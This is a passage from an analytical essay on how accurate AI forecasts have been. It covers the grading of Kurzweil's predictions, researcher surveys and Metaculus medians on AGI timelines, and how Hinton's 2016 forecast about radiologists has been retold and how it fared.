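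Where a few years' delay matters, both sides can sound reasonable, because a small error in the date on an exponential curve is a large error in the quantity. A critic called Kurzweil "laughably wrong" for predicting a supercomputer that could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. Kurzweil replied that he was only a few years out, since IBM was already building one for 2012. The fastest machine of 2010 was roughly eight times slower than the predicted one, a gap of three doublings, which takes three years to close if speed doubles every year.

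### What the percentages measure

People can disagree about how many predictions came true even when they use the same marks. For the 2019 predictions, 12% of the individual marks were "true", but Luu objected that this is not the share of predictions that were true, because volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the marks for each prediction, from 1 for true to 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, tried other rules on the same data. Six predictions had a median mark of "true", eight had an average below 2, and for 14 the most common mark was "true". The share of predictions counted as true therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on the rule.

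Graders disagreed, for example, about the prediction that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used. The most common grade was "true", but enough graders chose "false" or "weakly false" to bring the average to about 2.5. The graders presumably had different ideas of what "widely" means.

Luu also thought that the volunteers' haphazard choice of statements undermined the 2009 results. This criticism is fair for the Youtopia group, who could pick any statements they liked, but much weaker for Armstrong's nine volunteers, who each received the statements in a random order and mostly kept to it. One of the nine gave nearly a third of all the marks, but giving each person equal weight barely changed the totals. A more serious worry is that nine people recruited from online forums may tend to interpret the statements in the same way.

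None of these methods accounts for how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong told his graders not to penalize trivial ones, because things that look obvious afterwards may not have been obvious before. That is a sensible guard against hindsight, but it lets a forecaster improve his score by adding safe claims. The prediction for 2019 that graders rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Luu noticed that most of Kurzweil's successes were of this kind, such as his prediction that the world economy would not collapse.

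Armstrong considered even 30% far better than chance and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". But nobody knows what score random guessing would get on statements like these. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", but admitted on his blog, Cold Takes, that no clear numerical benchmark separates a fine record from a bad one. To measure the graders' leniency, a reader of Armstrong's trial suggested showing some graders each prediction and others its opposite, for instance that a technology "will not be ubiquitous". If the shares judged true add up to more than 100%, the graders are too lenient. Measuring Kurzweil's skill would also require predictions that other people made in 1999 about the same things.

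### The 2029 date

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats passing the test as the sign of human-level intelligence. He gave the 2029 date in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and has kept to it since.

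In 2002, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three human rivals for two hours apiece, so a chatbot that fools someone for five minutes would not settle the bet.

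Kurzweil has already explained why losing the bet might not prove him wrong. In a film he made, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would collect the money in that case, but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor was implying that he was wrong by centuries. Kurzweil has a point about the size of the error, and a forecaster who had spread his probability over the years around 2029 would deserve credit for a pass in 2033. But Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029.

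Others have changed the forecast when repeating it. Luu quotes an article by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. According to its headline, the Singularity will happen by 2029. Kurzweil expects the Singularity, when machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, in 2045. Diamandis supported the forecast with the 86% figure, which he attributed to the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's". Those predictions were all for 2009 and came from a single book, and Kurzweil graded them himself. The figure excludes his predictions for later years.

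Critics make mistakes too. AGIRecord, a page in the Boys Who Cried AI archive, quotes Kurzweil as predicting that computers would "routinely pass the Turing Test" in 2019 and counts this as a miss. But in the list that Luu graded, Kurzweil predicted that experts in 2019 would still dismiss the idea that any computer could pass. The archive probably misdated a prediction for 2029.

Kurzweil's unchanged date looks more impressive now than it once did, because the shift towards earlier dates that Sarma and colleagues described has brought other forecasters closer to it. An admirer can call this foresight, since Kurzweil named the year long before the recent progress in AI.

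Luck is also a reasonable explanation. If twenty people in the 1990s had each picked a year of the twenty-first century at random, the chance that at least one would come within two years of the true date is about 64%. We would remember that person and not the others.

Kurzweil never moved the date, which is unsurprising because he derives his forecasts from the growth of computing power. He believes this growth continues smoothly through wars and recessions, so little that happened after 1999 would have given him a reason to revise his forecasts. He did push back a forecast about life expectancy. Luu points out that in 2001 Kurzweil expected that within a decade medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016, he expected this to happen by 2029.

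### From eyeglasses to human-level AI

Kurzweil's poor record on gadget predictions gives some reason to suspect that his 2029 date is too early. His misses were mostly things that failed to arrive on time, and he did worse over twenty years than over ten. Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% of the predictions for 2009 at least weakly true, but only 24% of those for 2019. Some of that drop may come from stricter grading. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong asked whether each statement was true in 2019 itself, whereas he had allowed two extra years for the 2009 predictions.

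Readers of the 2019 results discussed two simple corrections to Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. If he is always ten years too early, it should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date is 2059. Both corrections assume that AI will be late in the same way as virtual reality. One commenter thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done better on software, since speech recognition and machine translation became good just before 2019. If that impression is right, the AI date is somewhat more credible than his other predictions.

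A high mark for Kurzweil's 2009 predictions would add little support to his 2029 forecast. He had founded companies that worked on speech recognition and reading machines, and products often take years to reach the shops, so he could foresee some of the 2009 market. Whether people wear computers as jewellery depends on what manufacturers can sell. A machine that passes Kapor's test needs both enough computing power and software that can answer two hours of questions convincingly. Predictions about cables or eyeglasses don't test whether that computing power leads to that software.

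Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more relevant to the date. He argues that Kurzweil extends curves without studying what produces them, and that he missed warnings about slowing processor speeds that undergraduates were learning at the time. If that is right, the smoothness of the curve is a poor reason to believe the 2029 date. Human-level AI may still be near, because other people reach similar dates by other methods. Putting a current AI system through the two-hour interviews would tell us more about who will win the bet than regrading the predictions for 2009.

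## "Always twenty years away" and "timelines are shrinking"

The old joke that AI is always twenty years away means that the forecast date gets a year later every year. The claim that timelines are shrinking should mean that forecasters keep moving the date earlier, so the two can't both be true of the same years. Kurzweil is an exception to both, having kept the same date for human-level AI since 1999. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) repeats the joke in one paragraph and calls it out of date in the next. Its headline puts AGI three years away, though its table lists an academic "consensus" of 2040 to 2050.

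### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

A well-known study, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), supports the joke. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who later organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, reduced each of the 95 to a single year.

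If a predictor gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, rounded down. If a predictor gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. Some predictors gave a date only for AI below or far above the human level, and he did not adjust those dates. A phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a range or a deadline, so he judged which was meant from the surrounding text. Under these rules, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, and his forecast would seem to fail thirteen years before the range ends.

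The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures, and that anyone using an AI timeline should greatly widen its range of uncertainty.

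They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

These numbers support the joke less than people who use it think. About two thirds of the expert predictions were outside the 16-to-25-year range, and Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range.

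A forecaster can also reasonably keep saying that AI is 20 years away. Suppose she gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance of still having no AI after 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so her median forecast is 20 years away. If ten years pass without AI, her median will still be 20 years away, which is consistent with her original forecast. But under her assumption, 70 years without AI had only about a 9% chance (0.966⁷⁰), so by then she should suspect that 3.4% was too high.

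### What AI Impacts corrected

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, noticed that the database had no column recording who was an expert. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the mistake to a column recording how each predictor had arrived at a date. One entry, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. It appeared 62 times, matching the number of "experts" in the paper, so an expert who gave an argument was counted as a non-expert.

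Five people, including Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the Life reporter who published the quotation that Minsky denied, counted as an expert.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant. He argued that their broader conclusion survived without the faulty comparison, because experts still disagreed widely, many old predictions had failed, and psychologists had good reasons to expect poor performance on this kind of task. The most important of those reasons is that most people who predict human-level AI never find out whether they were right, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day.

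Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field and counted how many had predicted AI in 10 to 25 years. The share was 54% for AGI researchers (people working specifically on general intelligence), 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. He thought every group except the last still favoured that range, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". On these figures, AGI researchers were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to make the kind of prediction the joke is about.

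According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned the database by removing summaries of surveys, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. After a few additions, the database had 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030.

AI Impacts preferred a different way of converting predictions into dates, partly because Armstrong's rules could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. It recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the median was 2037. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. That 18-year gap is based on only 13 and 16 predictions respectively, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise makes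 no difference to predictions.

The comparison with past failures is flawed in a different way, because short forecasts come due first and so are overrepresented among the failures. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects the inference that newer predictions must share the old ones' errors. It found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future. This is better evidence than the cluster for the joke that AI is always twenty years away, although most of the predictions came from the same two decades.

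All six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But the 1972 survey of computer scientists had a median of 50 years, so the six predictions probably reflect who chose to speak in public.

AI Impacts thinks two biases make the dates in recorded predictions too early. First, people with exciting predictions are more likely to publish them. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts this effect at less than a decade. The evidence is that surveys produced later dates than public statements by similar people in about half of seven comparisons. Second, optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates this effect at around two decades.

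The estimate of two decades is less well supported. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* relies partly on the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. But AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they are optimists or because they understand the subject better, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

The findings from 2012 that still hold are mostly about individual forecasts. The predicted dates differ by decades, so most of them must be wrong by decades, whoever made them. But the middle of a scattered set can still be close to the truth, and AI Impacts considers the predictions "potentially fairly informative" as a group. The rejection of the Maes-Garreau law also holds, because the cleaned data showed almost exactly zero correlation between forecasters' ages and how far away they predicted AI to be.

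### The survey medians since 2016

People who say that timelines are shrinking usually cite AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, uses the surveys as a check on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, whom it describes as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI". AI Impacts titled its newest report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and said in the subtitle that AI would come "sooner than we thought".

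In the surveys, some participants answer questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about the automation of every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives all four HLMI medians. The latest results date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026.

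| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance for all occupations | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 45 and 122 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 37 and 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 and 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 and 74 |

Portfolio summarizes the trend as a fall from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Eight years of that 27-year drop are just the time that passed between the surveys. If researchers had said 2061 every time, the forecast distance would have shrunk to 37 years without anyone changing their mind. The predicted date moved 19 years earlier, and that is the fair figure for the change.

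Almost all of that movement came after 2022. In the six years to 2022, the date for the HLMI question moved by two years, which fits neither the joke nor the claim of shrinking timelines. The date for the occupation question moved 26 years later over the same period, more than four times as fast as the joke requires, and then moved 48 years earlier in the next survey. AI Impacts summed up the change from 2022 to 2023 as a drop of "1-5 decades", which covers both questions. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* put the HLMI shift at 13 years instead of 12 because it gave the 2022 median as 2060.

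ChatGPT's release between those two surveys is the obvious explanation for the fall. But AI Impacts also expanded its sample from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, so some of the fall may come from the new sample. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the series is better evidence that the field's opinion changed than that particular researchers revised their forecasts.

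About 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied. AI Impacts suspects that the sample includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the sample is drawn from.

Starting the series earlier makes the trend even weaker. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from polls whose first results appeared in 2014. The 2023 median of 2047 lies inside that range. Measured from those polls, expert timelines lengthened and then returned to where they had been. This comparison is also imperfect, because the polls drew mostly on the pollsters' own conferences. But people who start in 2016 are also choosing a convenient year, since it has the latest HLMI date in the series.

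Each respondent supplied three pairs of answers, each made up of a year and a probability, so none of these dates is simply the middle answer on a list. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

Newspaper headlines can exaggerate the trend further by giving the earliest plausible date instead of a median. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) has a headline with the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Readers who compare that date with a median forecast from 2016 will think timelines have collapsed, even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

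### The wording of the question, and nearer milestones

The gap between the two columns of dates is as large as any trend. It was 56 years in the 2024 survey, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why it is so large. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour by whether machines "could be built" to do every occupation better and more cheaply, even if no employer buys them. So the gap shouldn't depend on how long employers take to adopt machines, though people sometimes explain it that way. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for full automation of labour should be no later than the HLMI date.

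The answers to the two questions may differ because the occupation question came at the end of a list of particular jobs, which may have reminded people of the difficult ones. Different participants answered each question, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found the same pattern as earlier surveys. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* can therefore cite the same survey as 80,000 Hours and argue the opposite.

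In his 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander writes that he thinks many respondents made up their answers on the spot. He gives a smaller example from the 2016 survey. When asked for the year by which a certain kind of image recognition would have a 50% chance of existing, researchers said 2020. When asked for the chance that it would exist by 2026, six years later, they also said 50%.

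Alexander also compared the surveys with events, which nobody can yet do for HLMI itself. The researchers gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander counted six of the 2016 medians he could grade as too early and six as too late, though his table seems to contain seven or eight that came late. Events fell outside the researchers' 90% range only once, when AI failed to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The researchers expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. The balance would look worse now, since AI has gone far beyond the 2016 forecasts in mathematics, where the median for publishable theorems was 2066.

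Six years later, AI Impacts asked mostly different researchers about the same milestones, and their forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the new median forecasts, and none arrived later. Some had already arrived when the survey went out. The researchers expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander's judges agreed that one had existed since 2019.

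A trick question might have confused people, so Alexander looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. The researchers had predicted that those would take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests an explanation that resembles the joke. Under "Platt's Law", named after Charles Platt, forecasts of transformative AI are always about thirty years out. He proposes that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard or moderately hard problem, whatever the current year. Someone who said "about six years" in 2016 about something that happened in 2023 would look prescient, but would look foolish for giving the same answer in 2022, despite having reasoned in the same way.

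The milestone forecasts partly fit the "always twenty years away" pattern. Over six years the typical forecast date moved three years later, while a date that always stayed the same distance away would have moved six. Some of the apparent skill of the 2016 forecasts was therefore probably luck, and good results on near milestones are a weak reason to trust the same people's dates for HLMI.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

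Anyone can join the forecasting website Metaculus, which gives more weight to users who have been accurate before. Its participants are experienced at forecasting but need not know much about AI, though writers often quote its medians as expert opinion. On the 56 resolved AI questions in Alexander's figures, Metaculus clearly beat a simple statistical rule, but its margin was only about 70% as large as it was across all questions.

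Metaculus's two best-known questions on AGI each list tests that a system must pass. "Weakly general AI" must pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder question also requires giving expert-level answers, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both require the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices. A commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* objected that a system could meet the conditions without being generally intelligent. Metaculus would then record AGI too soon. The commenter also objected that the question might never resolve because the conditions are ambiguous. In that case, the median forecast could move later no matter how fast AI improved.

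The dates have moved a great deal in both directions. The median for weakly general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason Alexander could identify, and fell again in April 2022. Many users attributed that fall to PaLM, a Google language model whose performance confirmed existing predictions about the benefits of greater computing power. One of the site's top hundred forecasters thought the earlier consensus had been "wildly out of line" with progress in the field. Someone quoting this question could show timelines shrinking by two decades or growing by 15 years, depending on the starting month.

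The median forecast for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was August 2028 on Metaculus's list of questions. Many people claimed during that year that timelines were shrinking, which was false of this series. On the harder question, ABC Money reported in March 2026 that the median had been "extended" to about November 2033, but by July it had moved earlier, to October 2032.

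The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and runs its own surveys, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert put AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) put it at 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

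Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave that a median probability of 80%, counting AGI as having arrived if most panellists agree that it exists. A forecaster who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it did, would put the overall probability of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Her unconditional median would be later than 2050, at the date when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. Saying "Experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore overstates the panel's confidence.

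A newer but much smaller survey points the other way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. A further 19% chose three to five years, which brings the total past half and puts the median answer between about 2029 and 2031.

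The Cybernews definition requires a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard to meet than HLMI or the institute's AGI. Treating this result and AI Impacts' 2042 as a single trend would show a dramatic fall in timelines, but differences in definition and sample could explain much of it.

### Votes reported as probabilities

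In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The paper describes three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Even in the slow scenario, it can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

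The institute first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers soon pointed out that the experts had answered a different question.

The original question contributed to the problem by asking which scenario would *best match* reality, with no option for "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to count that future as slow progress, and a future could count as rapid progress without meeting that scenario's full description. One of the report's authors agreed that the institute should have included the qualification.

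The other, more serious objection was that the forecasts were of vote shares, not probabilities. The institute had asked what percentage of its panellists would choose each scenario when they looked back from the end of 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

The published average can't distinguish between experts who hold different beliefs. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid". She sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. Another expert sees a 23% chance of progress so spectacular that everyone votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Averaged over both outcomes, his expected share is also 23%, but the single most likely share is zero, and he could reasonably have answered with either number.

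The institute asked forecasters to predict a future vote because nobody can measure directly whether progress was "rapid", while a vote produces a number it can use to score forecasters and reward the accurate ones. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, as long as the words "best matching" were added. By early December the institute had changed the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary under the announcement had already presented the original figure as a 23% chance of "AGI-like" progress by 2030.

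## Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists, 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton is a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and this is one of the best-known remarks about AI. Ten years later, hospitals could not find enough radiologists. A spoken remark this well known is harder to correct than the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, which the institute was able to correct within weeks.

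### Advice, forecast and hedge

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that argues for long timelines, includes a transcript of Hinton's remarks. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning would "do better than radiologists", because it would get far more experience. He then hedged, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

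Hinton conceded that the machines might take ten years, but he also claimed that existing radiologists could cover the work until then, so his advice to stop training new ones would hold either way. That second claim is a forecast about the supply of doctors, and it matters as much as the ten years.

Hinton never said what deep learning would do better than radiologists. His reason, that it would see more examples, suggests he meant reading scans. But his coyote comparison is a joke about radiologists' careers, so people had some reason to hear a forecast about jobs.

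Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the event, remembers that Hinton shared the stage with Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, and that nobody objected. Gans separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it.

### What the retellings kept

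Hinton kept his hedge that it might take ten years when he repeated the claim for Mukherjee's New Yorker article *AI versus MD* (2017), and the podcast Data Skeptic quoted the hedge the same year. The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work* dropped both the five-year and ten-year figures and quoted him as saying, "It's quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists." In the transcript, Hinton used the words "completely obvious" about his forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists, not about his advice to stop training them.

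The 2020 journal article *Artificial Intelligence: Is It Armageddon for Breast Radiologists?* omits Hinton's caveat that it might take ten years. It quotes the five-year forecast and "we've got plenty of radiologists already" as continuous text, without marking the cut. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times, opens with only Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists and his five-year forecast.

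Retellings have also changed the event Hinton predicted. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, describes the forecast as AI doing "all of the things radiologists can do". The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune article, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, makes the claim stronger. Boys Who Cried AI lists the remark as a labour-market prediction due in 2021 and marks it wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown.

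This also happens when people quote the hedge. A trainee radiologist quoted it in The New Republic, about two years before the ten-year deadline, but still said Hinton had predicted that "my job would be obsolete by now". A commenter on the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* also gave both deadlines, then said the test was whether radiologists would be "completely replaceable" by November 2026, leaving aside legal requirements.

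Hinton's own memory of the forecast has changed in the same way. In a Big Technology interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That version has no hedge, and it says radiologists would stop reading scans, whereas the original said AI would read them better. He also recalled the remark as "just a lecture at a hospital". He had told Mukherjee that he also said it at a hospital, so he was probably thinking of that occasion.

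### Whether deep learning did better

On the narrowest reading, the forecast came true almost at once. Deena Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But pneumonia is only one condition, and radiologists don't usually know in advance which condition they are looking for.

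Soon after the five-year deadline, Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues ran a broader test, reported in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022). They gave ten mock versions of one part of the British qualifying examination to a commercial product trained on more than 600,000 chest, bone and joint X-rays. Each mock had 30 X-rays from all over the body, and the pass mark was 90%. Twenty-six radiologists who had qualified within the past year took the same mocks.

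The product could not interpret 41 of the 300 images. Excluding these, it was right 79.5% of the time and passed two papers, while the average radiologist was right 84.8% of the time and passed four. Counting the 41 as wrong, as an examiner would for a human candidate, lowers its accuracy to 68.7%. It caught abnormalities about as often as the radiologists did but raised false alarms on normal images about twice as often. It correctly read half of the 20 images that most radiologists misread, so it could have been useful as a second reader. The score is limited evidence about AI in general because the study tested one product on plain X-rays, and its makers had never certified it for skulls, spines or abdomens, although radiologists have to read all of these.

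Narrow coverage is still the main weakness of commercial products. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo*. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, a bone radiologist recalls a demonstration in which a system found a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, which nobody had trained it to check.

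A model's performance can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when it moves to a new hospital, according to figures that Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* takes from Mousa. Imaging models may not stay so narrow. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported, in *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*, that the journal Science had published a general medical-imaging model from Alibaba.

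Other recent assessments of AI depend on whom it is compared with. Smithsonian Magazine reports that some tools read images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better. Its example is an analysis of 43 trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps during colonoscopies, but this compares doctors using AI with doctors working without it, and colonoscopy isn't radiology. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a Spanish radiologist says AI reads emergency X-rays of the chest, bones and joints as well as an ordinary radiologist, but not as well as a specialist in those images.

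Hinton's second deadline fell in October or November 2026, depending on the source. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes a similar tweet from October 2016, while 快科技 dates the prediction to November. Whether the prediction is judged correct depends much more on what counts as the predicted event than on the exact deadline.

| What "do better" means | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
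|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at some reading tasks | Met | Met |
| AI beats them across the images they normally read | Not met | Probably not met |
| Hospitals no longer need radiologists | Not met | Not met |

The second row uses the fairest reading, because Hinton compared deep learning with radiologists rather than with one of their tasks. On that reading, his forecast scores badly even with the hedge restored. If he meant an 80% chance by 2021 and 97% by 2026, his Brier scores would be 0.64 for the first date and 0.94 for the second. The hedge makes the first miss smaller but adds a second, more confident one.

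### Why hospitals still want radiologists

According to figures Gans quotes from Mousa, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and vacancy rates were the highest ever recorded. Mousa put average pay in 2025 at $520,000, up 48% since 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at $571,000. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400.

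People who correct Hinton sometimes make mistakes too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area as evidence against him, but technologists take images rather than interpret them, and Hinton's forecast was not about them. The summary of Dans's *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* (2026) says that demand for radiologists "has risen by 26%" in ten years. That number probably comes from the article in El Espectador, where 26% is the expected growth in the workforce over the next three decades, or less than 1% a year.

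The most common explanation for the continued demand is that reading scans is only part of the job. By Mousa's figures, radiologists spend 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and talking to patients. The economist Herpfer, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that if AI automates one or two tasks, doctors spend more time on the others.

Demand for scans also grows as they get cheaper. If all of a radiologist's work grows in proportion to the number of scans, AI that did all the reading would cut the work per scan by 36%, and a 56% increase in scans would keep the same doctors fully occupied. If AI only halved the reading time, a 22% increase would be enough. The head of a Spanish radiology department told Xataka that AI tools had often increased the number of reports his colleagues had to write.

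The law also slows adoption. An American company that retrains an approved model needs a new approval. In Europe, AI used for diagnosis must have effective human supervision. Gans reports that insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty model could harm many patients, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a diagnosis that AI missed.

Radiologists' continued employment is evidence about AI's abilities if they keep their jobs because AI reads scans badly, but not if regulation protects them. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks regulation protects them and says AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. The AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that the risk of errors would shift to patients.

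Hinton accepts the first two explanations. In a 2025 email to The New York Times, paraphrased on the blog New Savanna, he said that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Simon's sympathizers defended the 1957 predictions in the same way. In 2026 Hinton told Big Technology that he had failed to see that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the profession on one former student, a doctor who "didn't particularly like people" and took a job only interpreting scans.

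He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists do other things. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of another interview, reports his estimate that he was off by a factor of about three. Tripling the original five years would move the date to 2031.

### Using the case to argue about jobs and AGI

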